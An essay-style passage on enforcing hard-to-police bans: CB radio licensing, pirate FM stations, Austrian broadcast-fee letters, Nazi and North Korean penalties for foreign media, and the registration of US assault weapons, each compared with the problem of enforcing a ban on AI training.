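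Sales of citizens band (CB) radios rose sharply in the mid-1970s, and truckers routinely used them to warn each other about police radar and open weighing stations. AP (1977) reported that about 20 million sets were in use and that Americans had bought more of them in 1976 than in the previous 28 years combined. The licensing office could not seriously examine applicants. An examiner spent about two minutes on each application, according to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), a review by Congress's auditors.

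Nobody knew how many people used CB without a licence. When FCC inspectors checked trucks with CB radios, nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. Truckers had more reason than most users to stay anonymous, so the share among all users may have been lower. The FCC thought that a third of serious violators were unlicensed, while other estimates ranged from 50 to 80% of all violators. The estimates for violators leave out people who had no licence but otherwise followed the rules.

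The law gave unlicensed users little reason to apply for a licence. The FCC could fine only licence holders. An unlicensed user who broke the same rules normally got a warning letter, and the FCC referred only the worst cases for criminal prosecution. Skipping the licence saved $20 over five years and removed the risk of an FCC fine. James Quello, an FCC commissioner, said in a speech that the agency was asking Congress for power to fine unlicensed operators because sending these cases to the Justice Department led to too little enforcement, though he gave no estimate of the shortfall (Quello 1976). Congress granted the power in 1978.

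Licence holders had little to fear either. In the financial year 1974, the FCC assessed 1,159 fines when roughly a million people held licences, so a licence holder's risk of being fined was about 1 in 1,000. It collected $55,011 that year, about five cents per licence. Over three years it assessed $488,000 and collected $105,902, partly because it often cut $100 fines to $25. In about four cases out of ten, the offender paid nothing. The FCC could refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department, but its attorneys were reluctant to sue over such small sums. Officials also had to check first whether the offender had any assets to seize.

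Radio signals can be traced, but finding violators was slow. Operators had to announce their call signs, but many used nicknames such as Mule Skinner instead, and failure to identify the station was the most common violation that the FCC cited. FCC engineers then had to trace the signal from a vehicle with direction-finding equipment, which could take an hour for a single violator. The FCC had planned 13 travelling teams but had money for only four. The teams spent a few evenings in each city, and GAO found no lasting fall in violations. The FCC measured its success partly by listening again on Sunday evenings, when people used CB differently regardless of enforcement.

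One proposal was to make the radios transmit an identifying code whenever someone used them. The FCC estimated that most sets would not have the feature for six to eight years, because it could not refit the millions already in use. The system would also have needed a register of owners that kept up with resales, and some users would have altered their sets to defeat it. The FCC never required the feature on CB radios.

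Meanwhile, the people the FCC had reserved the channels for were leaving. GAO surveyed business users whose licences were about to expire, and 31% said they did not intend to renew. Most of those who gave reasons blamed congestion from hobby chatter.

The FCC gave up CB rules it could not enforce. In 1975 it stopped prohibiting chatter and said it would concentrate on worse offences, such as excessive power and deliberate interference. According to the Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020), Justice Department lawyers told the Attorney General that the CB rules were "virtually unenforceable" because the radios were easy to get and violations were commonplace. The *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* allowed the FCC to drop individual CB licences, and it did so in 1983.

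Dropping the licence requirement ended millions of offences and did little harm, because the licence had kept almost nobody off the air. The limits on power and frequency stayed in force, and some users kept breaking them. In a House debate in the Congressional Record (2000), Representative Richard Burr complained that a few people were taking advantage of CB radio's unlicensed status. Congress then let state and local governments enforce some of the CB rules. A regulator can retreat like this when an offence is mostly a nuisance, but nobody who accepts MIRI's view of superintelligence would accept such a retreat on AI training.

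### Pirate FM stations and the PIRATE Act

An unlicensed FM station is easier to find than a trucker with a CB radio because it usually broadcasts for hours from a fixed address and must stay on a frequency that its listeners know. Operators take the risk because big cities have few free frequencies for new stations, and many operators serve immigrant communities that licensed stations neglect. Licensed broadcasters object that pirate stations drown out their signals, including emergency alerts, and can interfere with public safety radio.

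The FCC can find these stations, but it has had trouble keeping them off the air. An operator who receives a warning can switch off, wait, and start again, perhaps at another address, and losing a transmitter costs little.

Congress responded with the PIRATE Act, which became law in January 2020. It raised the maximum fine from roughly $20,000 a day and $150,000 in total to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total. It required the FCC to make annual sweeps of the five cities or regions with the most pirate stations and to return within six months. The return visits address the weakness GAO had found in the CB teams, whose effect faded once they left town. The act also let the FCC punish landlords who knowingly allowed pirate stations on their property.

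Two years after the Act passed, the FCC (2022) reported that it had received no money to carry it out, although both the agency and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated the cost at $11 million. The pandemic had also kept its agents at home, and since early 2020 it had investigated pirate stations only when they threatened public safety, for example by interfering with aircraft communications. It had not yet chosen the areas to sweep. In its first two years, the Act raised F on paper, but p probably fell.

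The sweeps began in the last quarter of 2022. By the end of 2025 the FCC had hired six full-time employees under the Act, none of them in the latest financial year, according to the FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The agency was still developing its direction-finding vehicles, and the report gives no number for them. The table totals the cases listed in the report for the year to September 2025.

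| Action | Cases | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Final orders to pay a fine | 6 | $3,551,097 |
| Proposed fines | 10 | $750,322 |
| Settlements: sum due now | 3 | $26,000 |
| Settlements: further sum due if the operator breaks the agreement | the same 3 | $969,440 |
| Notices to landlords | 28 | none |

One broadcaster in North Miami accounts for two-thirds of the $3.6 million in final orders. Nine of the ten proposed fines were $60,000 or less, below the old overall limit, so the new maximum mattered in only a few cases. The report gives no figure for how much of the $3.6 million has been paid. The settlements suggest most of it may be uncollectible. A broadcaster in Brockton, Massachusetts, agreed to pay $10,000, plus another $587,775 only if he broke the agreement within twenty years.

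A suspended penalty of this kind can deter better than its collection rate suggests. The operator knows the exact sum, and the FCC knows who he is and where to listen for him. Former prisoners in Italy who knew how many extra months they faced responded to a similar threat. But someone who can pay only $10,000 now probably could not pay most of the remaining $587,775.

The FCC's figures do not show whether there are fewer pirate stations than before. The agency counts its own actions, which can rise because it is working harder, because there are more stations, or both. Its public database of stations, which opened in January 2023, records enforcement cases, so it has the same problem. The record in Brockton is discouraging but inconclusive. In December 2024 the FCC ordered fines in three cases there, and the following summer it settled with another operator and proposed to fine yet another.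 Some of these stations may have been on the air at the same time, in which case the later cases do not show that the earlier fines failed to deter. The FCC writes that pirate stations often stop for a while and then return.

### Landlords

A landlord is in some ways a better target for enforcement than the broadcaster. He has a building to lose, he can remove an antenna from the roof, and he gains little from the offence. Suppose he earns $6,000 a year by letting the space. If he faced the 2025 maximum fine of $2,453,218 and could pay it, an annual chance of punishment of about 1 in 400 would be enough to make him evict the station.

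To be liable, the landlord must also know about the station, so the FCC sends him a notice describing the broadcasts and the possible penalties. It can act against him if he continues to allow them. Internet providers received similar notices about file sharers, but the Supreme Court decided in the Cox case that knowledge alone did not make a provider liable. Congress, by contrast, had made landlords liable by statute.

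Of the 28 notices in the latest year, 17 came out of the sweeps. The FCC report lists no fine against a landlord that year. The notices may be working, since a landlord who evicts a station no longer risks a fine, or the FCC may seldom follow them up. To show which, the FCC would need to report how many of the 28 stations went off the air and stayed off, because an evicted broadcaster can rent another roof from someone who has not yet received a notice.

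### What an FCC fine is worth

In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided how far an FCC fine binds the person who receives it. The FCC had fined four mobile phone companies nearly $200 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies paid and appealed. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 ruling that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud without offering a jury trial. AT&T won in one appeals court, while Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint lost in two others.

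The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, reasoning that the fines are constitutional because they are not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The FCC cannot seize the money. An unpaid fine accrues no interest, and the agency may not hold it against the person in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case again, before a jury if the defendant wants one. Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with this reading of the Constitution but would have refunded the companies because they had paid believing they had to.

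The FCC thus kept its power to issue fines, but it is now clear that recipients can ignore them until the government wins in court. The trade publication Radio Ink, in *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*, called the ruling a landmark curtailing of the agency's power. The Congressional Research Service expects FCC practice to change little, but thinks that more people may refuse to pay and that the Justice Department may decline to sue in some cases. Phone companies still have a reason to pay that pirate broadcasters, who have no licence to protect, do not. The companies told the Court that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator".

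The ruling adds another probability to the expected penalty. Suppose the FCC fines one pirate station in ten each year and the fine is $60,000. If everyone paid, the expected penalty would be $6,000. If operators pay only when the Justice Department sues, and it sues over one fine in five, the expected penalty is

10% × 20% × $60,000 = $1,200

A station that earns a few thousand dollars a year from advertising would stay on the air. With the maximum fine, the same calculation gives about $49,000, which would deter nearly any small station whose owner could pay it. The settlements of $6,000 to $10,000 suggest that few owners could pay it.

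### Letters to Austrian households

In Austria, every household with a television or radio had to register and pay a yearly fee for public broadcasting, which was between €206 and €263 in 2005. People could receive the programmes without paying, and a household that only receives broadcasts sends out no signal for inspectors to trace. Yet 94% of households had registered. Governments that forbid their citizens to listen to foreign stations also have no signal to trace.

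The collection agency compared residents' records with its own register and treated any household missing from the register as a suspect. This worked because only about 1% of households had neither a television nor a radio. The agency wrote to the suspects first and then sent inspectors to those who did not reply. In 2004 inspectors detected evasion in about a third of these visits. An evader usually owed the fee for several past months and could be fined up to €2,180.

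In the autumn of 2005 the agency let economists vary its letters. Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2013), in *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, describe the experiment, which covered 50,498 suspected evaders. A random 5% received no letter. The rest received one of six versions, each with a reply form and a prepaid envelope:

- the agency's standard letter, which asked for a reply within 14 days;
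- the standard letter with a threat, which warned that a member of staff would contact anyone who did not reply, and mentioned legal consequences and considerable costs;
- the standard letter with the information that 94% of households had registered;
- the standard letter with a moral appeal, which said that evaders harm honest households;
- the threat combined with the information;
- the threat combined with the moral appeal.

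Within 50 days, 7.7% of the people the agency had written to had registered, compared with 0.8% of those who were not sent a letter. The threat raised registrations by about another percentage point, or 15%. The moral appeal and the information about other households did not increase registrations overall. The information may have helped slightly where evasion was common, but that result was not robust.

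The threat worked without any change in enforcement. It described what the agency already did to everyone who ignored a letter, so p and F were the same for all recipients and only the perceived risk could differ. To test whether the letters changed perceived risk, Fellner and colleagues showed them to more than 3,000 students at the University of Innsbruck and asked how likely an inspection was. Receiving any letter raised the students' estimates a good deal, and the threat raised them a little more. In the field, the threat also led people to register sooner, before the 14-day deadline.

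The effect of receiving any letter at all is larger but harder to interpret. People who receive a letter learn that the agency suspects them, but they are also reminded of the law and no longer need to find a form. The experiment cannot separate these effects, though Fellner and colleagues doubt that reminders mattered much, since the agency already ran about three broadcast advertisements a day.

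Most evaders probably ignored the letter. If two-thirds of the people who received the standard letter were evaders, about 13% of those evaders registered. If only one-third were, about 26% did. Most people who registered stayed registered. Six months later, 3.0% of those who had registered after a threat had cancelled, compared with 1.6% of those who had registered after a letter without one. The letters raised about €15 each in net revenue.

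Many of the suspects were innocent. About 29% of the people who received the standard letter wrote back to update their details or to show that somebody in the household was already paying, more than three times as many as registered. Replying took only a few minutes and the envelope was prepaid, whereas people wrongly accused of file sharing had much more to lose.

The method depends on a list that mostly singles out people who are breaking the law. Nearly every home had a television, so a home with no registration probably had an unregistered set. A register of computer owners would not single out the few who train forbidden models, and a letter to every owner would give none of them reason to think the authorities suspected him in particular.

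### How enforcement spreads to neighbours

Inspections in Austria also affected people whom no inspector visited. Rincke and Traxler (2009), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied the winter of 2005–06, when the agency had 207 inspectors, most of them part-time. That was about one for every 40,000 Austrians, close to the ratio of Prohibition officers to Americans in 1930. But the Austrian inspectors had the addresses of suspects, and the agency paid them €20 for each new registration. They produced 28,193 registrations in five months. They wore no uniforms and drove their own cars, so people could hardly know about an inspection unless somebody told them.

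Rincke and Traxler used snowfall to estimate how inspections affect registration. Inspectors may prefer towns with many evaders, which would bias a simple comparison of towns. But they were not paid for travel time, so during that winter's record snow they avoided places with bad roads. Snowfall therefore changed the number of inspections for reasons largely unrelated to residents' honesty. For every three households that inspectors detected, one more registered without a visit. If that ratio held throughout, inspections led about 9,400 further households to register.

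The method works only if snow affected registrations solely through inspections. This is plausible because people could register by phone or online, though bad weather might also have kept some from fetching a form at the post office. Rincke and Traxler conclude that word of mouth between households was the main channel. They could not observe the conversations, but a later study fits this explanation. *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (Drago, Mengel and Traxler, 2020) returned to the letter experiment and found that households without a letter were more likely to start paying if their neighbours had received one. The effect was concentrated among close neighbours.

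Traxler (2025) reviews a growing number of similar findings on taxes, traffic offences and financial crime. News of enforcement spreads only if people are willing to talk about it, and a television fee is easy to discuss with a neighbour. People who run a secret operation have fewer acquaintances who know enough to pass on a warning. Neighbours can also tell each other when nobody is enforcing the law, and Swedish file sharers seem to have discovered a lack of enforcement within months.

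Drago and colleagues found a weaker spillover where many nearby households had received the same treatment, so an agency with a limited budget may reach more people by spreading its letters out than by sending them all to one street. Kleiman and Kilmer's advice to concentrate punishment applies to offenders the authorities can already see.

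## Foreign broadcasts and films forbidden under threat of death

The Austrian agency looked for unpaid television fees by writing to homes missing from its register. A government that forbids people to listen to a foreign station has no such list, because offenders own the same radios as their neighbours and break the law at home by turning a dial. Two dictatorships tried to compensate with extreme penalties. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany threatened listeners with years in prison, and with death if they passed on what they heard. North Korea makes similar threats over South Korean films. Neither government had to worry about juries or elections, so Becker's scheme of rare detection and very heavy punishment should have had a better chance there than in a democracy.

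### The German decree of 1939

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, drafted a ban on listening to foreign stations. GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, has an English text of the *Decree on Extraordinary Radio Measures* (1939). Anyone who deliberately listened lost their radio and faced penal servitude (a harsher form of imprisonment), or ordinary prison in less serious cases. Anyone who spread foreign news that could weaken the country's defences faced penal servitude or, in particularly serious cases, death. Special courts tried these cases, and only the Gestapo, the secret police, could start a prosecution.

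Germans owned over 12 million radios, according to GHDI, and Goebbels at first wanted to confiscate them all. *Goebbels' „Außerordentliche Rundfunkmaßnahmen" 1939-1942* (Latour, 1963) reproduces the ministers' letters on the subject. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, persuaded Hitler to drop the idea, because the government would have lost its best way of speaking to the people. Hess also thought that heaps of radios decaying in courtyards would make a very bad impression. The justice minister, Franz Gürtner, opposed the listening ban itself. He warned that it would leave people helpless against informers, and he saw no place for a special death penalty. Hitler read his objections and overruled them.

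According to *Strafurteilen zum Trotz, sein Ohr dem Ausland geliehen*, the historian Michael Hensle's study of south-west Germany, the government later considered fixing radios to approved stations or removing the parts that received short wave, but gave up because of the technical effort and the cost. Robert Wagner, the Nazi party chief of Baden, suggested in 1943 that confiscating a tenth of all sets would be enough of an example. Goebbels refused, again because he needed the radios for propaganda. The government jammed the BBC and had promoted cheap sets that usually could not receive distant stations, but most households with a radio owned a better one.

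### Rare punishment and published sentences

The courts convicted 36 people under the decree in 1939, 830 in 1940, 721 in 1941, 985 in 1942 and 878 in 1943, according to Latour. The statistics behind these figures seem to stop in mid-1943, so the last one may cover only half a year. British estimates from the time, which Hensle considers realistic, put the BBC's German audience at one to three million. For 1942 this gives a chance of conviction between

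985 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 1 in 3,000 and 985 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1,000

American file sharers ran a similar risk of a lawsuit in 2004. A listener's true chance of conviction was probably lower, because these estimates leave out people who listened only to other forbidden stations, such as the Swiss one that dominated the south-west.

The Gestapo caught more people than the courts convicted. Hensle estimates from surviving files that the Gestapo sought prosecution for at most 20 to 50% of the listeners it caught. If so, it caught roughly 2,000 to 5,000 people in 1942, and a BBC listener's risk of being caught was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,500. Many of those it did not seek to prosecute got a warning, spent a few days or weeks in custody or lost their radio, but the Gestapo could also send people straight to a concentration camp.

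Sentences were much lighter than the decree's reputation suggests. In the files Hensle studied from the special court in Freiburg, the average sentence for listening alone was under a year in less serious cases. For spreading news, the average was a little over a year and a half of penal servitude, and the longest sentence in any radio case was three and a half years. If each year of listening carried a risk of between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,000 of ten months in prison, a listener's expected penalty was two to seven hours in prison per year.

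That figure leaves out the worst outcomes. From 1940, men of military age sentenced to more than a year of penal servitude (later two years) got no credit towards their sentence for time served during the war. The only way out was to fight, and many of those who fought in penal units were soon killed. The Gestapo also rearrested some people after their release. A Freiburg health insurance inspector who had listened to foreign broadcasts with a group of fellow Catholics served his sentence and then died in Dachau.

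Official figures list 11 death sentences for radio offences in 1943, out of 5,336 in total. The true number was higher, because the People's Court, which tried political crimes, often convicted listeners of treason as well, and the statistics counted them under treason. Hensle nevertheless calls it a legend that people lost their lives merely for listening, at least in the special courts. Newspapers abroad gave a different impression. Wanganui Chronicle's *Death for Listening-In* (1941) reported that a man in Nuremberg had been condemned "for listening to foreign broadcasts", but the two-sentence report may have left out that he had also passed on what he heard.

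The government encouraged this impression. Goebbels wrote in December 1939 that people were listening a great deal and that he would have some draconian sentences passed and published: "Perhaps that will help." In January 1940 all German stations broadcast a lawyer's talk about the ban. *Nazi Anxiety*, a foreign press report from that month, says the official warning threatened death for anyone who invited others to listen, which went well beyond the wording of the decree. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, had told Gestapo offices to bring only clear cases that would lead to exemplary punishment. Hensle suspects that the aim was to deter people while using few resources. That is close to Becker's recommendation, with publicity used to raise the perceived risk above the true one.

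Large numbers of people kept listening despite the ban. In 1941 the Nazi party had its block wardens, each responsible for 40 to 60 households, attach a warning slip to the tuning knob of every radio. Ernst W., a metalworker, later confessed that his curiosity had been greater than his fear. The party's own security service reported that people took the slips as an insult, and its Munich office worried that some owners were first learning from them that foreign stations could be heard. When Hess flew to Britain that May and the government took three days to explain it, listening surged. Party officials in Brandenburg complained that hundreds of people were listening in every district, but said that arresting them all would bring workplaces to a standstill.

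### Denunciation

The Gestapo seldom heard a forbidden broadcast itself. About half of the radio cases in Freiburg can be traced to informers, and Hensle thinks the real share was higher. Informers were mostly neighbours, relatives, lodgers or acquaintances, since others rarely had the chance to overhear. Many had private motives. In July 1941 a soldier who was trying to evict his tenants wrote to the Gestapo that they were probably listening to Moscow at night. The flat became vacant as a result of their prosecution.

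Informing was also risky. One man who reported his neighbours after a quarrel went to prison too, because he had listened with them ten months earlier. Hensle thinks that news of such cases discouraged others from informing. He also says that many Germans saw listening as a minor offence and did not want to send anyone to penal servitude for it. The chief prosecutor in Karlsruhe reported in October 1939 that surprisingly few denunciations had come in. Andreoni's argument about juries may therefore apply to neighbours as well, and a heavier penalty may lower p even in a country without juries. The German evidence for this is thin, since nobody can count the people who knew and kept quiet.

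### North Korea's law of 2020

North Korea passed its Law on Rejecting Reactionary Ideology and Culture on 4 December 2020, according to Daily NK's *North Korea’s law on rejecting reactionary ideology and culture*. Daily NK is a news outlet in Seoul with contacts inside the country, and most of what outsiders know about the law comes from texts it obtained. Watching or possessing South Korean films, dramas or music carries five to fifteen years of forced labour. Bringing in South Korean films carries life in a labour camp or death, depending on severity, according to a table published by Daily NK (2021). Failing to report a known offence is also punishable.

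The government softened some of these penalties in August 2022, but the amended text still allows the death penalty for smuggling in or distributing films from enemy countries, or encouraging others to watch them in groups. A 2023 law makes spreading South Korean ways of speaking punishable by death and calls for public executions to alarm the population. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Justice Publishes "Commentary on North Korean Criminal Law"* reports that, according to South Korea's justice ministry, amendments in December 2023 introduced the death penalty into the 2020 law. The texts Daily NK obtained already contained the death penalty, so the ministry may mean that the amendments widened its use.

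Both regimes kept some marginal deterrence by punishing sharing much more harshly than private use.

The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) reviewed North Korea's record from January 2014 to May 2025 in *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), interviewing 314 people who had left the country. One of the office's senior officials said that the death penalty was "more widely allowed by law and implemented in practice" than a decade earlier (Global Issues, *DPR Korea*, 2025). Distributing foreign media is now among the crimes reportedly punished by public execution, according to GCHRAGD's *High Commissioners Report on the Democratic Peoples Republic of Korea* (2025). North Korea rejects such findings. Its foreign ministry accused the Secretary-General of following "hostile forces" when the UN published another report in 2026, according to Kim's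 *North Korea slams UN report on human rights abuses as 'propaganda'* (2026).

La Opinión's *Corea del Norte endurece ejecuciones por ver series y música extranjera* (2026) reports a count of death sentences by the Transitional Justice Working Group, a human rights organization in Seoul. The group found that North Korea condemned 38 people to death for offences involving foreign culture, religion or "superstition" in the five years after it closed its borders in January 2020, up from seven in the previous five years. That is about eight a year. If a million of the country's roughly 26 million people watch foreign films in a year, and all 38 were condemned for that, a viewer's yearly risk of a death sentence is about 1 in 130,000. Even if the group missed nine cases out of ten, the risk would be 1 in 13,000. The risk of a labour camp must be much higher, but no reliable figure exists.

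Some of those caught pay a bribe instead of serving a sentence. Amnesty International interviewed 25 people who had left North Korea, and Antena 3's *Coreea de Nord a executat copii de liceu* reports their accounts of richer families paying officials to avoid punishment. A heavier sentence does not further deter a family whose bribe already takes everything it owns. Bribery also gives officers a reason to search more homes. But money and connections do not always protect people. In January 2022 the authorities publicly executed a woman in her twenties and her partner for watching and sharing South Korean films, La Opinión reports, although her father was a senior official in the state security ministry. They forced about 300 people to watch the execution.

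### Surveys of people who left

In a survey of 6,351 North Korean escapees published by South Korea's Ministry of Unification in 2024, more than 80% of those who left between 2016 and 2020 said they had watched foreign videos at home, compared with fewer than 10% of those who left before 2000. *A Quiet Opening*, a 2012 study by the research organization InterMedia, found that about half of its sample had watched a foreign DVD.

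These samples probably overstate how common viewing is. Most escapees come from the provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggled films are cheap and easy to find, and about three-quarters are women. People who enjoy South Korean dramas may also be more likely to leave for South Korea. Still, even a quarter of the survey's figure would mean that a fifth of the population, about five million people, had watched foreign videos.

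The surveys also provide little evidence about the 2020 law, because hardly anyone has escaped since the border closed. The last of Amnesty's 25 interviewees left in June 2020, six months before the law passed, and most were between 15 and 25 when they escaped. One of them described executions for watching *Squid Game*, a series first shown in 2021, but had heard the story from another escapee. Amnesty's interviews are better evidence of punishment before the law than of the law's effects.

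### Searches, neighbours and phones

North Korea combines heavy penalties with technical controls and surveillance. Its factories make radios that receive only state stations, a measure Germany had rejected as too expensive, and owners must register their sets. Households belong to neighbourhood units of about 20 to 40 families, whose leaders report on residents. Special squads search homes without a warrant for foreign films. Escapees have described officers cutting a building's electricity before a search so that people could not remove discs from their players. Smugglers then switched to memory sticks and cards, which are easier to hide or swallow.

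The state enforces the ban most thoroughly through phones and tablets. In 2016 the German security researchers Florian Grunow, Niklaus Schiess and Manuel Lubetzki examined a North Korean tablet. It opened a file only if the government had digitally signed it or it had been created on the same device, so a film copied from a friend's memory card would not play. The tablet also took screenshots while in use, which the owner could see but not delete. In 2025 the BBC examined a North Korean phone that Daily NK had smuggled out. The phone took a screenshot every five minutes and stored the pictures where the user could not open them.

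Such a device makes offenders easier to catch. A German radio kept no record of the stations its owner had listened to, so the police needed a witness or a confession. A North Korean officer can stop someone in the street and look through their phone. The record works like the wage reports that made Danish employees honest, except that, as far as outside researchers can tell, an officer still has to inspect the device. Some users have disabled the checks, and others watch films on older players that have none. Proposals to redesign consumer chips so that they block or log forbidden computation rely on the same idea.

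The North Korean government can execute people for distributing a film, yet it also pays for squads, informers and special software, so it evidently doesn't trust the penalty to be enough. The squads and neighbourhood units are weaker evidence of this, because they also look for dissent, illegal travel and private trade, and a police state would have them anyway. The file checks are better evidence, since their main purpose is to keep unapproved material off devices. German leaders didn't think severe penalties were enough either. They jammed stations and considered altering radios, but gave up that idea mainly because of the expense and their own need for the sets.

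### Whether fear worked

The threat may have deterred many people, although millions broke the ban. Even the highest British estimate amounts to only about one BBC listener for every four German radios. Fear probably kept some Germans from listening, though jamming, weak radios and loyalty to the regime also did.

The timing of listening gives a little more evidence that fear deterred people. American army researchers questioned 666 people in Hesse in 1945. Of those who admitted listening to foreign stations, 23% said the battle of Stalingrad had prompted them and another 19% said they first listened after the Allied landing in Normandy. If these answers are accurate, many people obeyed the ban until they badly wanted news of the war, as the rule G < p × F predicts. But people with little interest in foreign news would have waited even without a ban, and by 1945 Germans had a reason to claim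 that they had listened.

The case that fear kept listening private is stronger. The BBC repeatedly told its audience to be careful, and most people listened with family or close friends. Hensle found that prosecutors referred only three of the 109 radio cases in Freiburg to the People's Court as possible treason. In one, a Belgian worker had written down foreign reports for French prisoners of war, some of whom then wanted to mutiny. A government that mainly feared such consequences could tolerate millions of silent listeners. But Germany also crushed every other form of opposition, so the decree was only part of the reason listening stayed private.

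North Korean viewers are similarly secretive, and some evidence suggests that the recent executions have frightened them. Kang Gyuri, who escaped in 2023, told the BBC that three of her friends had been executed over South Korean content and that people had become more afraid since 2020. This is only one account, and fear can make people hide their viewing without giving it up. Greg Scarlatoiu, head of the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, a campaigning organization in Washington, told reporters that the children of the urban elite are still hooked on smuggled South Korean pop culture and American action films. These families have the most to lose, but they are also the most able to pay bribes.

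## Guns that owners must register or hand in

A government that bans a durable good has to deal with people who bought it lawfully and still have it. Unlike North Koreans who hide South Korean films, these people broke no law when they got it. Owners of graphics cards would be in the same position if a ban on AI training ever reached consumer hardware. The government can let owners keep the good if they register it, or order them to hand it in. Governments have tried both with semi-automatic rifles, which reload themselves after each shot.

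### Registration in Connecticut, New York and Illinois

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The following April the state banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles, which the law calls assault weapons. Owners could keep theirs if they registered them by the end of 2013. They also had to declare any magazine (the box that feeds cartridges into the gun) that held more than ten rounds.

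By April 2014, Connecticut had received 50,242 weapon registrations and 38,209 owners had declared magazines, according to the governor's office's *One Year Later, Historic Gun Violence Prevention Bill Is Making Connecticut Safer* (2014). Nobody knows how many such guns people owned, which makes compliance hard to judge. Haar (2014), in *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, reported two estimates, both from the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association.

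The lower one starts from the 460,000 background checks that dealers made on Connecticut rifle buyers between 1998 and 2013. About a quarter of the rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, the most popular banned type:

460,000 × 25% = 115,000

This estimate leaves out private sales and other banned models, but it also counts rifles that owners later sold or took out of state. The higher estimate is 372,000. *How many large capacity magazines are there in Connecticut?*, by the blogger mikeb302000, reproduces the method from a report by the legislature's researchers. The NSSF used Connecticut's share of American background checks to estimate the number of guns in the state, then assumed that about 30% of the rifles used large magazines and that each gun had four magazines, which gave 2.4 million magazines. By these two estimates, the weapon registrations cover between 14% and 44% of the rifles.

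Possessing an unregistered banned gun in Connecticut is a felony with at least a year in prison, and Haar wrote that the state had probably created tens of thousands of new felons. But *Chapter 943* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024) makes a first offence a misdemeanor for people who can prove they owned the gun lawfully before the ban and who have followed the rules on where they may keep and use it. The General Assembly capped the fine for a first offence involving an undeclared older magazine at $90. If the chance of punishment is 1%, the expected penalty is at most 90 cents.

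New York passed a similar law, the SAFE Act, in January 2013. According to *New York Gun Owners Defy SAFE Act*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, failing to register is a misdemeanor or a felony, with a possible prison sentence of one to four years. The state police released the registration figures only after a court ordered them to. In total, 23,847 people had registered 44,485 weapons.

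Registrations are usually compared with an NSSF estimate of one million, which The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015) describes as up to a million owners and Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016) as a million guns. A gun advocate quoted in Utica Observer-Dispatch's *SAFE Act under assault* (2015) guessed two to four million guns. New York has about five times Connecticut's population, so the two Connecticut estimates would imply 575,000 to 1.9 million of these rifles in New York if ownership rates were the same. Four million therefore looks too high. Even if the total were 575,000, owners would have registered only about 8% of the guns. New York City has long had stricter gun laws than the rest of the state, so the true total may be lower still and compliance somewhat better.

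Illinois banned sales of assault weapons in January 2023, after a gunman killed seven people at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park, and gave existing owners until the end of the year to register theirs. Bishop (2024), in *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*, reports that 29,357 people registered 68,992 guns. The 1.2% is a share of the 2.4 million residents who hold a firearm owner's card, which is the wrong comparison because not all of them own a banned gun. A reader of Capitol Fax's *Lost in the weapons registry coverage is the actual assault weapons ban* (2024) objected that he held a card and owned no gun. If one cardholder in ten owned a banned gun, about 12% of those who had to register did so by the deadline.

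| State | Penalty for a first offence | Guns registered | Estimated number owned | Implied share registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Misdemeanor for earlier lawful owners, otherwise a felony | 50,242 | 115,000 to 372,000 | 14 to 44% |
| New York | Misdemeanor or felony | 44,485 | 575,000 to 4 million | 1 to 8% |
| Illinois | Misdemeanor | 68,992 | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the estimates come from the gun industry or opponents of the laws, who had reason to make compliance look low. Still, New York's figure would have to be very wrong for compliance there to have been above half.

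### Why owners kept quiet

Mike Lawlor, Connecticut's top criminal justice official, told a radio reporter that the state knew no more about who had unregistered guns than about who had illegal drugs (Cohen 2014, *New Law Stubs Toe On A Tough Unknown*). He said anyone caught with an unregistered gun would be "in a lot of trouble", but he ruled out searches and thought that otherwise law-abiding people would probably avoid a felony conviction for a first offense. Owners thus heard from the government that the chance of being caught, p, was low and that the penalty, F, was lower than the statute suggested.

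Connecticut had a way to raise the chance of catching owners who had not registered their guns. Lawlor told Haar that the police could write to people who had passed a background check for a military-style rifle but had not registered one. Austria's broadcasting agency found evaders in much the same way. Some people on the list would have sold their rifles, but using it would still be far better than searching at random. The list would miss anyone who had bought privately. A similar gap in sales records leaves investigators unable to trace the owners of roughly a million AI chips.

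Many owners also feared what the state would do with the register. Critics of New York's law saw registration as the first step towards confiscation, according to GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015). Suppose a rifle is worth $1,500 to its owner, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that the state will one day take registered rifles without paying. Registering then costs him $300 on average. Not registering carries a 1% chance of a penalty worth $20,000, which costs him $200 on average. He therefore doesn't register, even if he doesn't mind filling in the form.

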